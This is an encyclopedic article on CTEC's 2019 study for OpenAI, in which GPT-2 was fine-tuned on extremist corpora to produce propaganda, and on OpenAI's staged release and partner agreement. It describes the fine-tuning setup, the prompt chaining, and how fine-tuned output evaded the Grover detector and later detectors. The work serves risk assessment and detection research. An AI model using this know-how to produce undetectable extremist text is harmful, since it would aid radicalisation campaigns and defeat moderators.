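# The Middlebury CTEC assessment of GPT-2 for extremist misuse (2019)

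## GPT-2's staged release and the terms of CTEC's access

In 2019 researchers at the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, California, trained the language model GPT-2 on extremist texts from four ideologies (white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism). They found that the model could quickly be trained to produce propaganda consistent with each one. A detection program missed most of this machine-written text but rarely misclassified human writing. OpenAI, GPT-2's developer, had given CTEC early access to the model, and in November 2019 it published CTEC's findings as an appendix to its report on the release.

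### GPT-2 and fine-tuning

GPT-2 continues text that a user has started. It calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step until it has produced a paragraph or a page. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make it better at predicting the next word. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million (124M) to about 1.5 billion (1.5B).

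GPT-2's output was good for its time but uneven. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 post announcing the model, reported that it produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water.

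That weakness matters here because jihadist speeches and anarchist magazines are fairly esoteric compared with most of the web, so an extremist who only typed a prompt into GPT-2 could not count on good results. The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, in which the user continues the model's next-word training on a much smaller set of chosen texts. This shifts the model's parameters toward the vocabulary, style and themes of those texts, while the model keeps most of its general command of English. In February, OpenAI gave the harmless example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which let its researchers generate a review for a given star rating and product category. CTEC's experiment was broadly the same, but with manifestos instead of reviews.

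Fine-tuning of this kind requires a copy of the model's parameters, so someone who can only send prompts and read the answers cannot do it. Publishing the parameters is therefore more consequential than putting up a demonstration. Once the developer publishes them, anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain the model on anything, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

### Four releases in nine months

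In February 2019, OpenAI released a paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It was concerned about four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It did not list terrorist propaganda, but acknowledged that there could be other misuses it could not yet foresee.

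The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model from the paper. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about publishing such systems. In a May update, it described two parts of its approach. The first was staged release, which means publishing the smaller versions of a model first and the larger ones later, with time in between to study the risks. The second was sharing the larger versions early with selected outside partners.

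*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, gives the following timeline.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | Announcement and technical paper |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
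| August | 774M | First version of the report, with a template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5B | Updated report with CTEC's study, a stronger detector |

The posts of February and May label the three smaller models 117M, 345M and 762M. OpenAI later corrected these parameter counts, but the models are the same.

When OpenAI released the 774M version in August, it said that it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, and that a finding from a partner could plausibly change the plan. CTEC's findings could therefore, at least in principle, have affected the release. But by then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model that same month. Any protection from restricting access would therefore be short-lived, which matters when judging how strict the terms of access were.

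### CTEC and the other partners

OpenAI made agreements with four research organisations, each with its own task:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
- CTEC studied how terrorists and extremists might misuse GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", inputs designed to bring out a model's leanings on matters such as race, gender or conspiracy theories.
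- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and whether a detector built for one language model works on another.

The Texas project overlapped with the second half of CTEC's, since CTEC also ended up testing a detector on fine-tuned output. Only CTEC's and Cornell's results appear as appendices to the November report.

CTEC was barely a year old in its current form. The Middlebury Institute had revived and renamed its terrorism research centre in autumn 2018, when Jason Blazakis arrived to direct it. The institute gave the centre three fields of work: terrorist finance and sanctions, extremist messaging online, and the role of special operations forces. According to the Middlebury Institute's profile *Jason Blazakis*, he directed the State Department's Counterterrorism Finance and Designations Office from 2008 to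 2018, where he advised the Secretary of State on sanctions against people, organisations and states.

Alex Newhouse, the report's first author, became CTEC's data analyst and research lead in January 2019, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. It also lists a master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies from December 2018 and work that year processing and analysing the Islamic State's own documents. Throughout 2019 he also held a data governance job at Sony's PlayStation business. He received a second master's degree, in analytics with courses in machine learning, in 2021.

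The third author, Kris McGuffie, was the centre's deputy director and had come to the subject from writing and editing. According to the Middlebury Institute, she researches violent and radicalising discourse online. The Middlebury Campus' *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* (2020) reported that, in a lecture with Newhouse early that year, she analysed an antisemitic tweet phrase by phrase, showing how its opening sentence casts the reader as somebody's pawn and the rest supplies the supposedly missing truth. She also described how extremists pack coded references to several ideologies into a few words that insiders easily understand but outsiders don't.

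The team knew extremist language and counterterrorism policy well but had less experience with machine learning, most of it held by one person. This balance suited the study better than the reverse would have, because a machine-learning group could have fine-tuned GPT-2 easily but had little idea whether adherents would find the output convincing. The team's limited machine-learning experience is a reason to check its measurements more closely than its account of the threat.

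When CTEC announced the partnership, it quoted Newhouse on how "extreme actors may fine-tune language models to scale up information operations", along with public relations and radicalisation. OpenAI had worried in February about fake news. In the CTEC report, which Solaiman and colleagues reprint, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie argue that extremists may have little interest in fake news and want instead to post commentary on current events and to flood the conversation under a popular video or in a Facebook group. For that purpose, a comment need only respond roughly to the original post, and its ideological slant may matter more than its content. If they are right, a model can be useful to an extremist well before it can write a convincing news article, and OpenAI's February list overestimated how capable a model must be to cause harm.

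### What the partners agreed to

OpenAI gave its partners access in two ways. Some signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model for research, some got a secure interface through which they could generate text from the larger versions, and a partner could have both. In Appendix A of the November report Solaiman and colleagues summarise the agreement's main terms:

- The partner may use the model only for internal research, and only for "Approved Uses" that an exhibit to the contract sets out for that partner. It may not hand the model to anyone else, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission.
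- Every four weeks the partner updates OpenAI on its research, and at the end of the evaluation period it delivers a written report.
- The partner sends OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It may not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI may withhold only on safety grounds.
- OpenAI guarantees nothing except that it holds the rights to the model. Its own liability is "significantly limited", and the partner's is unlimited.
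- The agreement ends with the evaluation period, and either side can leave earlier on 30 days' notice.

This is a summary of a generic agreement, and CTEC's signed contract may differ on any of these points. OpenAI described "extensive negotiation" with prospective partners and concluded that no standard approach to sharing a model would fit everybody. The judgement that follows is about the template and applies to CTEC only to the extent that it signed similar terms.

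There is a real safety case for having OpenAI review the manuscript. A paper on training a model to write terrorist propaganda could include working instructions, a collection of training texts or samples good enough to post, and OpenAI might spot technical details that would help an imitator but that the researchers had missed. The ban on publishing derivative works makes sense for the same reason, since on any natural reading it covers fine-tuned models, and there was no need for CTEC to release a jihadist version of GPT-2. However, the ban also prevents other researchers from checking CTEC's results on the same models. OpenAI did limit its veto, and under these terms it could not block a paper for being embarrassing or wrong.

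How much the restriction to safety grounds protects a partner depends on the partner's subject. If the Oregon group had found that GPT-2 was badly biased, OpenAI would have struggled to call the finding a danger to the public, so the restriction would have given the group some protection. But CTEC studied dangerous use. Nearly any result, and certainly any alarming one, would count as a safety matter, so the one permitted ground for refusal covered almost the entire paper. The summary mentions no outside arbiter, no appeal and no deadline for OpenAI's answer. The 30 days only set how early the partner must send the manuscript, and if OpenAI never replies, the partner still lacks the written approval it needs.

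The reporting and termination clauses add to this. With updates every four weeks, OpenAI would learn of an unwelcome result long before a manuscript existed, and it could end the agreement on a month's notice without giving a reason. These terms can have an effect even if everyone acts in good faith, because researchers who depend on a company for access, and want access to its next model, have reason to be tactful.

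Unlimited liability is the hardest term to defend. OpenAI was fairly concerned that a careless partner might leak an unreleased model, but a cap on liability, or a clause confined to leaks, would have met that concern. CTEC was a small university centre; Gudbergsdottir, in *The Terror File*, counts a little over a dozen student and alumni researchers there, with a foundation grant paying for McGuffie's post. Terms like these favour institutions with large legal departments and give other institutions a reason to ask only cautious questions.

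There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed the CTEC report's main result. In its November post announcing the 1.5B model, OpenAI listed "GPT-2 can be fine-tuned for misuse" as the second of five findings and credited CTEC with it. This is decent evidence about the main result, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI influenced the report's wording or emphasis, or whether experiments were left out, because only OpenAI and CTEC know what the drafts contained.

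OpenAI and CTEC were also closer than the word "partner" might suggest. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie co-authored the November report in which OpenAI explains why it went ahead with the release, and CTEC announced the study under the line "CTEC and OpenAI release report". The record on money is thinner. The template grants the model free of royalties, and its summary mentions no fee in either direction. Newhouse lists raising funds for CTEC from clients in the technology industry but does not name OpenAI as one of them. The study is best read as collaborative research by competent specialists rather than an independent audit, and OpenAI did not present it as an audit.

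Norms have since moved in evaluators' favour. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to these models and not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. Under OpenAI's template, a paper could not be published until the company approved it. Signatories also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, whereas the template left the partner with unlimited liability. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the code's provisions cover models already on the market, and in 2019 the company was sharing a model it had not yet decided to publish.

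## Fine-tuning GPT-2 on four ideologies and judging the output

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie began the CTEC study, which Solaiman and colleagues reprint, by supposing that an extremist group would fine-tune a language model on manifestos to get a cheap generator of text that keeps the ideology of the originals while varying the wording. They hypothesised that the group could use it to introduce potential recruits to an ideological position, and to signal to existing members by injecting very extreme text into otherwise normal conversations.

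Both uses depend on how readers respond. A recruit has to take the text seriously, and a member has to recognise it as coming from the movement. CTEC tested the more basic question of whether the output resembled the training texts, mostly by counting words.

### The four corpora

CTEC compiled one corpus, or collection of texts, for each ideology:

- White supremacism: the manifestos of five men who committed or attempted mass shootings.
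- Jihadist Islamism: English translations of several years of speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State.
- Anarchism: mainly lesser-known writings, including 22 issues of a magazine from a primitivist, radical-environmentalist collective and an anarchist book.
- Marxism-Leninism: mostly older political theory, including works by Lenin and Mao, Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book* and a 1988 treatise from Peru's Shining Path. CTEC explained that modern texts from non-state groups of this kind are rare.

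These corpora differ in more than ideology. One consists of translated religious speeches, while another includes economic theory from 1917. This becomes a problem when CTEC uses vocabulary to measure ideology, because vocabulary could distinguish the corpora by subject alone. Some of the labels are also imprecise. CTEC's example of a Marxist-Leninist training text appears to come from Gaddafi's *Green Book*, which he presented as an alternative to both communism and capitalism.

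CTEC gives no word counts. The longest of the five manifestos, by the man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, runs to about 1,500 pages, and the others are far shorter. Unless CTEC shortened it, most of the white supremacist model's training text came from one author.

Manifestos are also an awkward choice for a study motivated by worries about comments under videos and posts in Facebook groups. In CTEC's follow-up, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) acknowledged that the fine-tuned GPT-2's text always kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto. Such text would stand out in a comment thread.

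### Training and sampling

CTEC fine-tuned a separate model on each corpus, after only basic cleaning to remove web addresses. According to McGuffie and Newhouse, training on the attackers' manifestos took 10 to 12 hours on a modestly powered virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. CTEC chose the machine to match the means of a group without state backing. A single determined person could therefore manage the computing.

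CTEC does not state which of GPT-2's four sizes it fine-tuned. It may have been one of the smaller ones, since CTEC used a modest machine and the 1.5B model would have strained the memory of a single graphics card in 2019. The size matters because results from a version OpenAI had already published would reveal little about what the withheld version added.

The stated length of training is also odd. CTEC trained each model for 500 epochs, "a threshold chosen to prevent overfitting". An epoch is one complete pass through the training texts, and fine-tuning usually takes a handful. Overfitting means a model learns those texts so closely that it repeats them instead of generalising, and extra passes generally make it worse. After 500 passes through a small corpus, a model should be able to reproduce long stretches of it.

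CTEC may have meant steps, which many fine-tuning programs count instead. Each step covers only a small batch of text, so 500 of them could be fairly little training, and the remark about overfitting would make sense. But 10 hours seems long for 500 steps of training a small model. An outsider can't settle the matter without the training code and the corpus sizes.

CTEC prompted each model with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and used the last sentence of the generated text as the next prompt. It repeated this until it had four pieces, then joined them into one output. CTEC made about 50 such outputs per model, plus several dozen without any prompt.

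CTEC chose this chain partly to observe GPT-2's longer-term recall and coherence, but it is a poor test of recall. Each new piece started from a single sentence, so the model had no access to anything earlier. If the fourth piece kept to the theme of the first, that is useful evidence of a consistent leaning, but not of memory. The opening prompt also made the task easier than it would be in practice, since a manifesto follows naturally from it, while a propagandist flooding a forum needs replies to whatever other people have just posted.

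### Measuring ideology by vocabulary

CTEC acknowledged that an "ideology score" would be hard to calculate and used vocabulary as a proxy. Its first tool was tf-idf (term frequency-inverse document frequency), a standard way of finding the words that set one text apart from others. In its basic form, tf-idf multiplies a word's share of the text by the logarithm of the ratio of all texts to those containing the word. The logarithm shrinks as more texts contain the word.

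In a set of four 100-word leaflets on baking, sailing, chess and knitting, "flour" might occur five times in the baking leaflet and nowhere else. Its score there would be 5/100 × ln(4/1), or about 0.069. If "water" also occurs five times in the baking leaflet but appears in the sailing leaflet too, it scores only 5/100 × ln(4/2), or about 0.035. If "the" occurs eight times in the baking leaflet and appears in all four, it scores 8/100 × ln(4/4), which is zero.

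CTEC listed the top ten terms for each model. The terms for GPT-2 without fine-tuning covered many topics, while those for each fine-tuned model were consistent with its ideology. CTEC concluded that GPT-2 picks up the "nuances" of an ideology fairly quickly during fine-tuning.

The lists show that fine-tuning changed what the models wrote about. But ten words can't show nuance or which side a text is on. A news report about the Islamic State, or a sermon against it, might well have much the same top ten words as one of al-Baghdadi's speeches. CTEC also reports no measurements from partway through training that would show how quickly the change came.

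CTEC then ran two topic models, which group texts by the words that tend to occur together. The first, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each text and compresses the counts into a few dimensions, so that texts with similar vocabulary end up close together. CTEC made it assign each output to one of four topics, and the outputs clustered clearly by ideology.

The second method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It estimates both from the word counts. The researcher then reads each topic's leading words and decides what the topic is about. CTEC's run produced four topics with 20 leading words each. The last column below is an interpretation.

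| Topic | Some of the leading words | Corpus it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | imperialism, capitalism, proletariat, bourgeoisie, party | Marxist-Leninist |
| 2 | say, time, make, go, know, good | None in particular |
| 3 | allah, crusader, mujahideen, syria, islamic_state | Jihadist |
| 4 | people, european, nation, society, anarchist, state | White supremacist and anarchist, mixed |

The topics separate the ideologies less clearly than Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie suggest. They saw a clear division between anti-capitalism, anti-imperialism and "anti-Islamist extremism", with right-wing extremism the only topic "not immediately apparent". But they refer to three topics although their table has four, and the words for anti-capitalism and anti-imperialism appear together in the first. Anarchism has no topic of its own either, since "anarchist" appears in the fourth beside "european" and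 "nation". Only the two ideologies with the most distinctive jargon are clearly distinguished.

Even perfect clusters would have proved little, because the outputs of four models fine-tuned on baking, sailing, chess and knitting should separate just as well. A harder test would have used corpora on the same subject by people who disagree, such as al-Baghdadi's speeches and those of Muslim clerics who condemn him. Prompting the unmodified GPT-2 with a paragraph from each corpus would also have helped show how much fine-tuning added.

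CTEC does not report checking whether the model copied its training texts, though it could easily have searched the outputs for long runs of words from them. A model that mostly repeats its sources gives an extremist little more than copy and paste would, and platforms can catch its output by matching it against known manifestos. CTEC judged that one right-wing output was partly based on a section of the Norwegian attacker's manifesto, which is a possible sign of copying.

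### What the samples look like

The printed samples are more informative than the statistics. CTEC published excerpts from five of roughly 200 prompted outputs and found their messaging fairly consistent with each source. The Marxist-Leninist sample matches its source best. It is a fluent passage, in the style of a party journal, about reactionary positions inside the workers' movement.

The anarchist sample reads like a mainstream article on inequality. It contains an opinion survey and a comparison of countries' Gini coefficients, a standard measure of inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. It places Canada a "close second" to the United States, yet gives it a coefficient 0.4 lower, which is an enormous gap. Nothing in the excerpt is recognisably anarchist. The text seems to draw more on GPT-2's general web training than on the anarchist corpus. This is the opposite of overfitting, and a reason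 to doubt that the model made 500 full passes over that corpus.

The jihadist sample has the right vocabulary but makes little sense. It starts as a call to support the caliphate and drifts into garbled names and images. Just before the excerpt breaks off, it turns into a condemnation of al-Baghdadi and his followers, although the training data included al-Baghdadi's own speeches. The text would score well as Islamic State prose on a word count, but a supporter would surely notice the problem.

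CTEC found a similar failure in the right-wing output above, which attacks Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam. This probably happened because the manifesto's author sets out his opponents' arguments to refute them. Next-word training doesn't label which sentences an author believes, so a model can reproduce the arguments he rejects.

CTEC described such inconsistencies as few but did not count them or explain how it chose its samples. In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse tried to avoid cherry-picking by taking every example from the first or second attempt at a prompt.

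### The reader survey

In August 2019, OpenAI reported that CTEC had "confirmed" that fine-tuning GPT-2 on narrower datasets tends to increase the "perceived humanness" of its text. Solaiman and colleagues repeated the claim in November, in a report that includes the CTEC study. But the study contains no data on how human the text seemed to anyone. CTEC's researchers read the outputs knowing that a machine had written them. Perhaps they gave OpenAI an informal impression, and "confirmed" was too strong a word for it. Cornell did survey readers for OpenAI, but about news stories.

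CTEC planned a future survey that would ask extremism experts and laypeople to distinguish real extremist texts from synthetic ones, score the texts for coherence, fluency and style, and describe their arguments. Linguists at the Middlebury Institute would separately look for contradictions and other signs of machine authorship. This was the right plan because it would have tested whether the text convinced its intended readers, or at least people who knew those readers well.

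CTEC appears never to have published the survey. When McGuffie and Newhouse lectured on their work in early 2020, The Middlebury Campus reported that professors of linguistics and political science were involved, but it gave no results. In their paper later that year, the two still recommended a survey on believability as a next step. Newhouse's overview of his own work, *Research*, lists that paper but no survey, which is only weak evidence because the overview is selective.

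In 2019, CTEC wrote that the models could produce "substantively consistent text". By 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse were describing the same finding more strongly, as "convincing extremist manifestos", although CTEC had published no test of whether they convinced anyone.

### What experts made of synthetic extremism

Another team later ran a survey of this kind. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) asked academics to judge synthetic text imitating paragraphs from Islamic State magazines and posts from forums for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The respondents had all published peer-reviewed research on the kind of language they were judging.

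Stéphane Baele described the work in a guide for CREST, a British research centre on security threats. His team fine-tuned a language model and generated thousands of texts under conditions that an extremist group might realistically face. Much of the output was "junk" that nobody would believe. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the jargon made small corrections, such as fixing geographical errors. A small minority was highly credible without any changes. Longer texts needed more correction.

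The experts then judged a random sample of the synthetic texts, mixed with genuine ones, in two tasks. In the first, they decided whether each text came from the Islamic State (or, in the other survey, from incels) without knowing that a machine had written some of them. They attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group 87% of the time, one percentage point more often than the genuine ones. In the second, the researchers told them that some texts were synthetic. The experts did only slightly better than chance and had little confidence in their answers.

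This survey is much better evidence than CTEC's, and it supports CTEC's concern, because it shows that short synthetic texts could pass as genuine among experts. But people had selected and edited the texts, so the 87% doesn't describe raw output. The proportion of raw output that is junk matters just as much for judging the threat, and CTEC's methods could not have revealed it, because junk can be full of the right words. The survey also measured whether experts attributed the texts to the Islamic State, not whether the texts persuaded them.

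The CREST guide, however, is wrong about the earlier work. CTEC fine-tuned GPT-2 on four corpora in 2019, but Baele writes in the guide that CTEC used a series of prompts to make GPT-2 produce radical prose, and that the potential of fine-tuning "remained unevaluated". CTEC's study based on prompts alone came in 2020 and concerned GPT-3. CTEC had not tested whether the fine-tuned output would fool a knowledgeable reader.

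A cruder trial took place on a live forum. According to Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a later survey of extremist uses of the technology, the developer and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model in 2022 on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. A bot then posted tens of thousands of the model's messages on the same board, and users took a long time to work out what was happening. This was a stunt without a control group, and a bot can easily blend in on an anonymous board full of abuse. Still, it was closer to the flooding that CTEC feared than any manifesto is, and the training posts matched the setting where the output appeared.

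### CTEC's second thoughts on GPT-2

In 2020, CTEC's McGuffie and Newhouse called fine-tuned GPT-2 models "brittle" because a model fine-tuned on white supremacist text could not easily be adapted to produce Islamist text. A group that wanted text promoting a different ideology had to collect another corpus and spend more hours on training.

GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt, such as tweets, emails or paragraphs from a forum. In one test, McGuffie and Newhouse asked it about the QAnon conspiracy theory and got mostly neutral, factual answers. When they asked the same questions again after three sample questions with conspiratorial answers, GPT-3 answered as a believer would. This took seconds and no further training. Users no longer needed technical skill, but they did need access to a hosted copy of the model, which at the time meant going through OpenAI.

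## Testing whether a detector could spot the text

The second half of CTEC's study was about defence. If platforms could recognise a fine-tuned model's output automatically, they could remove it in bulk, and cheap propaganda would be less of a worry. In the CTEC report, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie reasoned that GPT-2's potential for abuse would be significantly greater if fine-tuned text got past detectors much more often than ordinary GPT-2 text did. They tested one detector, Grover, which other people had built. The report describes no other work on detection, although the magazine *Wired* wrote that CTEC made detection tools.

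### How Grover works

Grover, a language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, has the same design as GPT-2. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites so that it could write a fake article to fit a given headline. They then turned a copy of it into a detector. The detector processes a whole article, and a small added layer uses the model's internal numbers at the end of the text to classify it as "human" or "machine". After training on 5,000 real articles and 5,000 written by Grover, the largest version correctly classified 92% of new articles, compared with 73% for the best rival detector.

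A generator makes a good detector partly because its own text lacks very unlikely words. To avoid nonsense, programs like Grover usually discard the least likely words at each step, such as those that together make up the bottom 4% of probability. Human writers sometimes use such words. If their choices roughly followed the model's probabilities, a 100-word human text would have only about a 2% chance (0.96^100) of containing none of them. A long text with no unlikely words is therefore probably synthetic, but a detector can use this clue only if it assigns words much the same probabilities as the generator does. Fine-tuning changes the generator's probabilities, which may be one reason why it makes detection harder.

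CTEC used Grover "zero-shot", without first training it on output from the models CTEC was testing. This was realistic because a moderator who encounters a new propaganda model won't have a labelled collection of its output.

There was some reason to expect Grover to spot the text. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead developer, reported in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that it recognised news articles by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy "in a completely zero-shot setting". But those were news articles from a model that nobody had fine-tuned. The developers also cautioned on the project's web page, *Grover* (2019), that performance might degrade in practice.

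CTEC also wrote that Grover improves rapidly after seeing even small amounts of a new model's output. The original Grover experiments only partly support this. When Zellers and colleagues trained the detector on a few dozen or a few hundred articles from the target model, and no other synthetic text, its accuracy stayed around 50%, the level expected by chance. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller version of the same model raised accuracy to about 78%. CTEC could have tried retraining Grover on some of its own roughly 200 prompted outputs, but it reported only the zero-shot test.

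### A steep fall in detection

CTEC ran its texts through the public Grover classifier on the Allen Institute's website. Grover was much less accurate on text from fine-tuned GPT-2 than on ordinary GPT-2 text, labelling only "a small percent" of the fine-tuned output as machine-written. Its accuracy on human writing was "near-100%". CTEC charted the results but gave no exact figures in its prose. It acknowledged that the sample was small.

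A detector that answered "human" every time would also score 100% on human text, so that score alone doesn't show that Grover can tell the two kinds of text apart. If Grover caught 2% of the fine-tuned texts and made no mistakes on human ones, its accuracy on an even mix of the two would be 51%.

Grover may still have scored the synthetic and human-written texts differently. A detector calculates a score and compares it with a threshold, which may be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of text. Zellers and colleagues had found signs of this problem with news articles. Grover's accuracy rose from 92% to 99% when it had to pick out the synthetic article from a pair with the same headline, rather than classify one article at a time. Comparing the scores of CTEC's synthetic texts with those of the manifestos and speeches they were based on would have shown whether a different threshold could separate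 the two.

The cause of the fall is also uncertain, because fine-tuning changed both the model and the genre of its output, from general web prose to manifestos and sermons of a kind that was rare or absent in Grover's training data. Testing a GPT-2 fine-tuned on news, or on harmless text equally unlike news, would have helped to separate the two effects. The models may also have copied from their training texts. If a model repeated a manifesto word for word, Grover would have been correct to classify that text as human-written.

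CTEC concluded from this one test that real-time detection of fake extremist text "remains unrealistic". The test was weak evidence for such a general claim, although later research has mostly supported it.

### The "reasonable suspicion" argument

CTEC did not consider the result a complete failure for Grover. It argued that moderators need not catch every post, since they are often interested in networks of accounts, which produce a lot of text. If experts can trust the detector's "human" labels, then even one or two percent of "machine" labels for a particular actor or network is enough for "reasonable suspicion" that a language model is in use.

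The idea is clever and its logic is sound, but whether it works depends on the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as machine-written. Suppose a network publishes 1,000 posts and the detector catches 2% of synthetic text.

| False-positive rate | Expected flags if every post is synthetic | Expected flags if every post is human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 1 |
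| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 |

Twenty flags are strong evidence if the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human text, but no evidence if it wrongly flags 2%, because a network of real people would produce just as many. All three rates could be described as "near-100%" accuracy on human text, so we can't tell from CTEC's phrase whether its argument works.

The middle row is more favourable to CTEC than it may appear. If the posts are independent and the rate is exactly 1%, an all-human network would reach twenty flags by chance only about once in 300 times. Twenty flags are therefore fairly good evidence against a network that investigators already suspect for other reasons. But a platform that screened 10,000 innocent networks would wrongly flag about 30 of them. And if the true rate for a particular community were 2%, twenty flags would be ordinary. Collecting more posts reduces the effect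 of chance but does not correct a wrong estimate of the rate.

A small sample can't establish a rate this low. As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* human texts may still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A detector that makes no mistakes on 100 human texts could therefore have a rate of 3%, and the argument fails at that rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts with no errors, which is a lot to put through a web demonstration.

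The human texts would also have to resemble what real people in an extremist network post. Those people may post slogans, scripture, translated speeches and passages copied from one another, whereas Grover's training examples of human writing came from professional news. If the difference affects Grover's results, it may flag real extremists far more often than journalists. CTEC doesn't state in its text how many human texts it tested or what kind they were. Even for news, Zellers and colleagues wanted people to stay involved in moderation because a detector could flag real articles as machine-generated.

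### OpenAI's own detectors

OpenAI tested three kinds of detector in 2019. The first was a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words. The second had no detector training and judged a text by the probability GPT-2 assigned to it. OpenAI called this approach "zero-shot", a term also used for CTEC's test of Grover, which had been trained as a detector but not on text from CTEC's models. The third, which performed best, was a classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output. It was based on RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text rather than writing it.

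| Detector | Accuracy on text from the 1.5B model | After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-2's own probabilities | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa classifier | About 95% | OpenAI gave no figure |

The first two rows come from notes by Clark, Radford and Wu and apply to one common way of generating text. In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues mention a drop to 76% after fine-tuning. That figure is for the detector in the second row, which lost less than 6 points. The headline figure of 95% is for OpenAI's best detector, so the 19-point difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

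The word-count detector's accuracy fell by 22.5 points, but Clark and colleagues attributed about half of the drop to the reviews being shorter than the web pages in the original test, since short texts are harder to classify. Fine-tuning still made detection harder, as it did in CTEC's test. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because OpenAI measured accuracy on a mix of human and synthetic text, where guessing scores 50%, while CTEC reported the share of synthetic texts that Grover caught.

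OpenAI judged 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work on its own. When it released the 774M model in August, it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Accuracy has to be this high because a detector would screen so many posts. If its mistakes fall evenly on human and synthetic text, a detector with 95% accuracy wrongly flags 50,000 out of every million human posts. At 99.9% it flags 1,000, and at 99.99% it flags 100.

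This standard applies to decisions about individual posts. CTEC's network argument holds even if a detector misses nearly everything, as long as its false-positive rate is similarly low. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI later discontinued its own text classifier because it was not accurate enough.

### Detecting fine-tuned text in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have become very good at recognising text from models whose output they were trained on. The best detector in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) was trained on a large collection of AI-generated text and reached up to 99.6% accuracy on a benchmark covering 21 language models. For text from an extremist group's private model, however, recent evidence supports CTEC's assessment.

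The closest modern counterpart to CTEC's test is *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study from Canada's National Research Council. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko generated about 500,000 short social media posts on eleven controversial topics, using both standard models and versions fine-tuned on real tweets. The commercial detector GPTZero was 94.5% accurate on a mix of human posts and posts that the standard GPT-4o had written from a description of a topic, but its accuracy fell to about 50% on posts from the fine-tuned versions. None of the four off-the-shelf detectors exceeded 61% accuracy on fine-tuned output, and one of them, OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector, scored between 52% and 60%.

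Dawkins and colleagues also trained a detector on output from the model it had to catch, an advantage CTEC had not given Grover. The detector was 99.9% accurate for the standard GPT-4o but only 71.6% for the fine-tuned version that was hardest to detect. Results were worse when the training text came from a model fine-tuned in the same way on a different amount of the same data, so a platform that obtained one group's model might get only limited help in detecting text from another group's. Human readers correctly identified the source of a post only 54% of the time when the synthetic posts came from a fine-tuned model.

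These were tweets, and detectors generally do better on longer texts, but they can miss those too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that detectors flagged 97% of the literary passages that models wrote from prompts alone, but only 3% when ChatGPT had been fine-tuned on one author's complete works. The 2025 study used a far better model and newer detectors, but the 3% is close to the "small percent" that CTEC saw from Grover six years earlier.

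One explanation is that many current detectors have learned to recognise chatbot style. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that commercial detectors often classify text as human when it comes from a model that, like GPT-2, has had no chatbot training.

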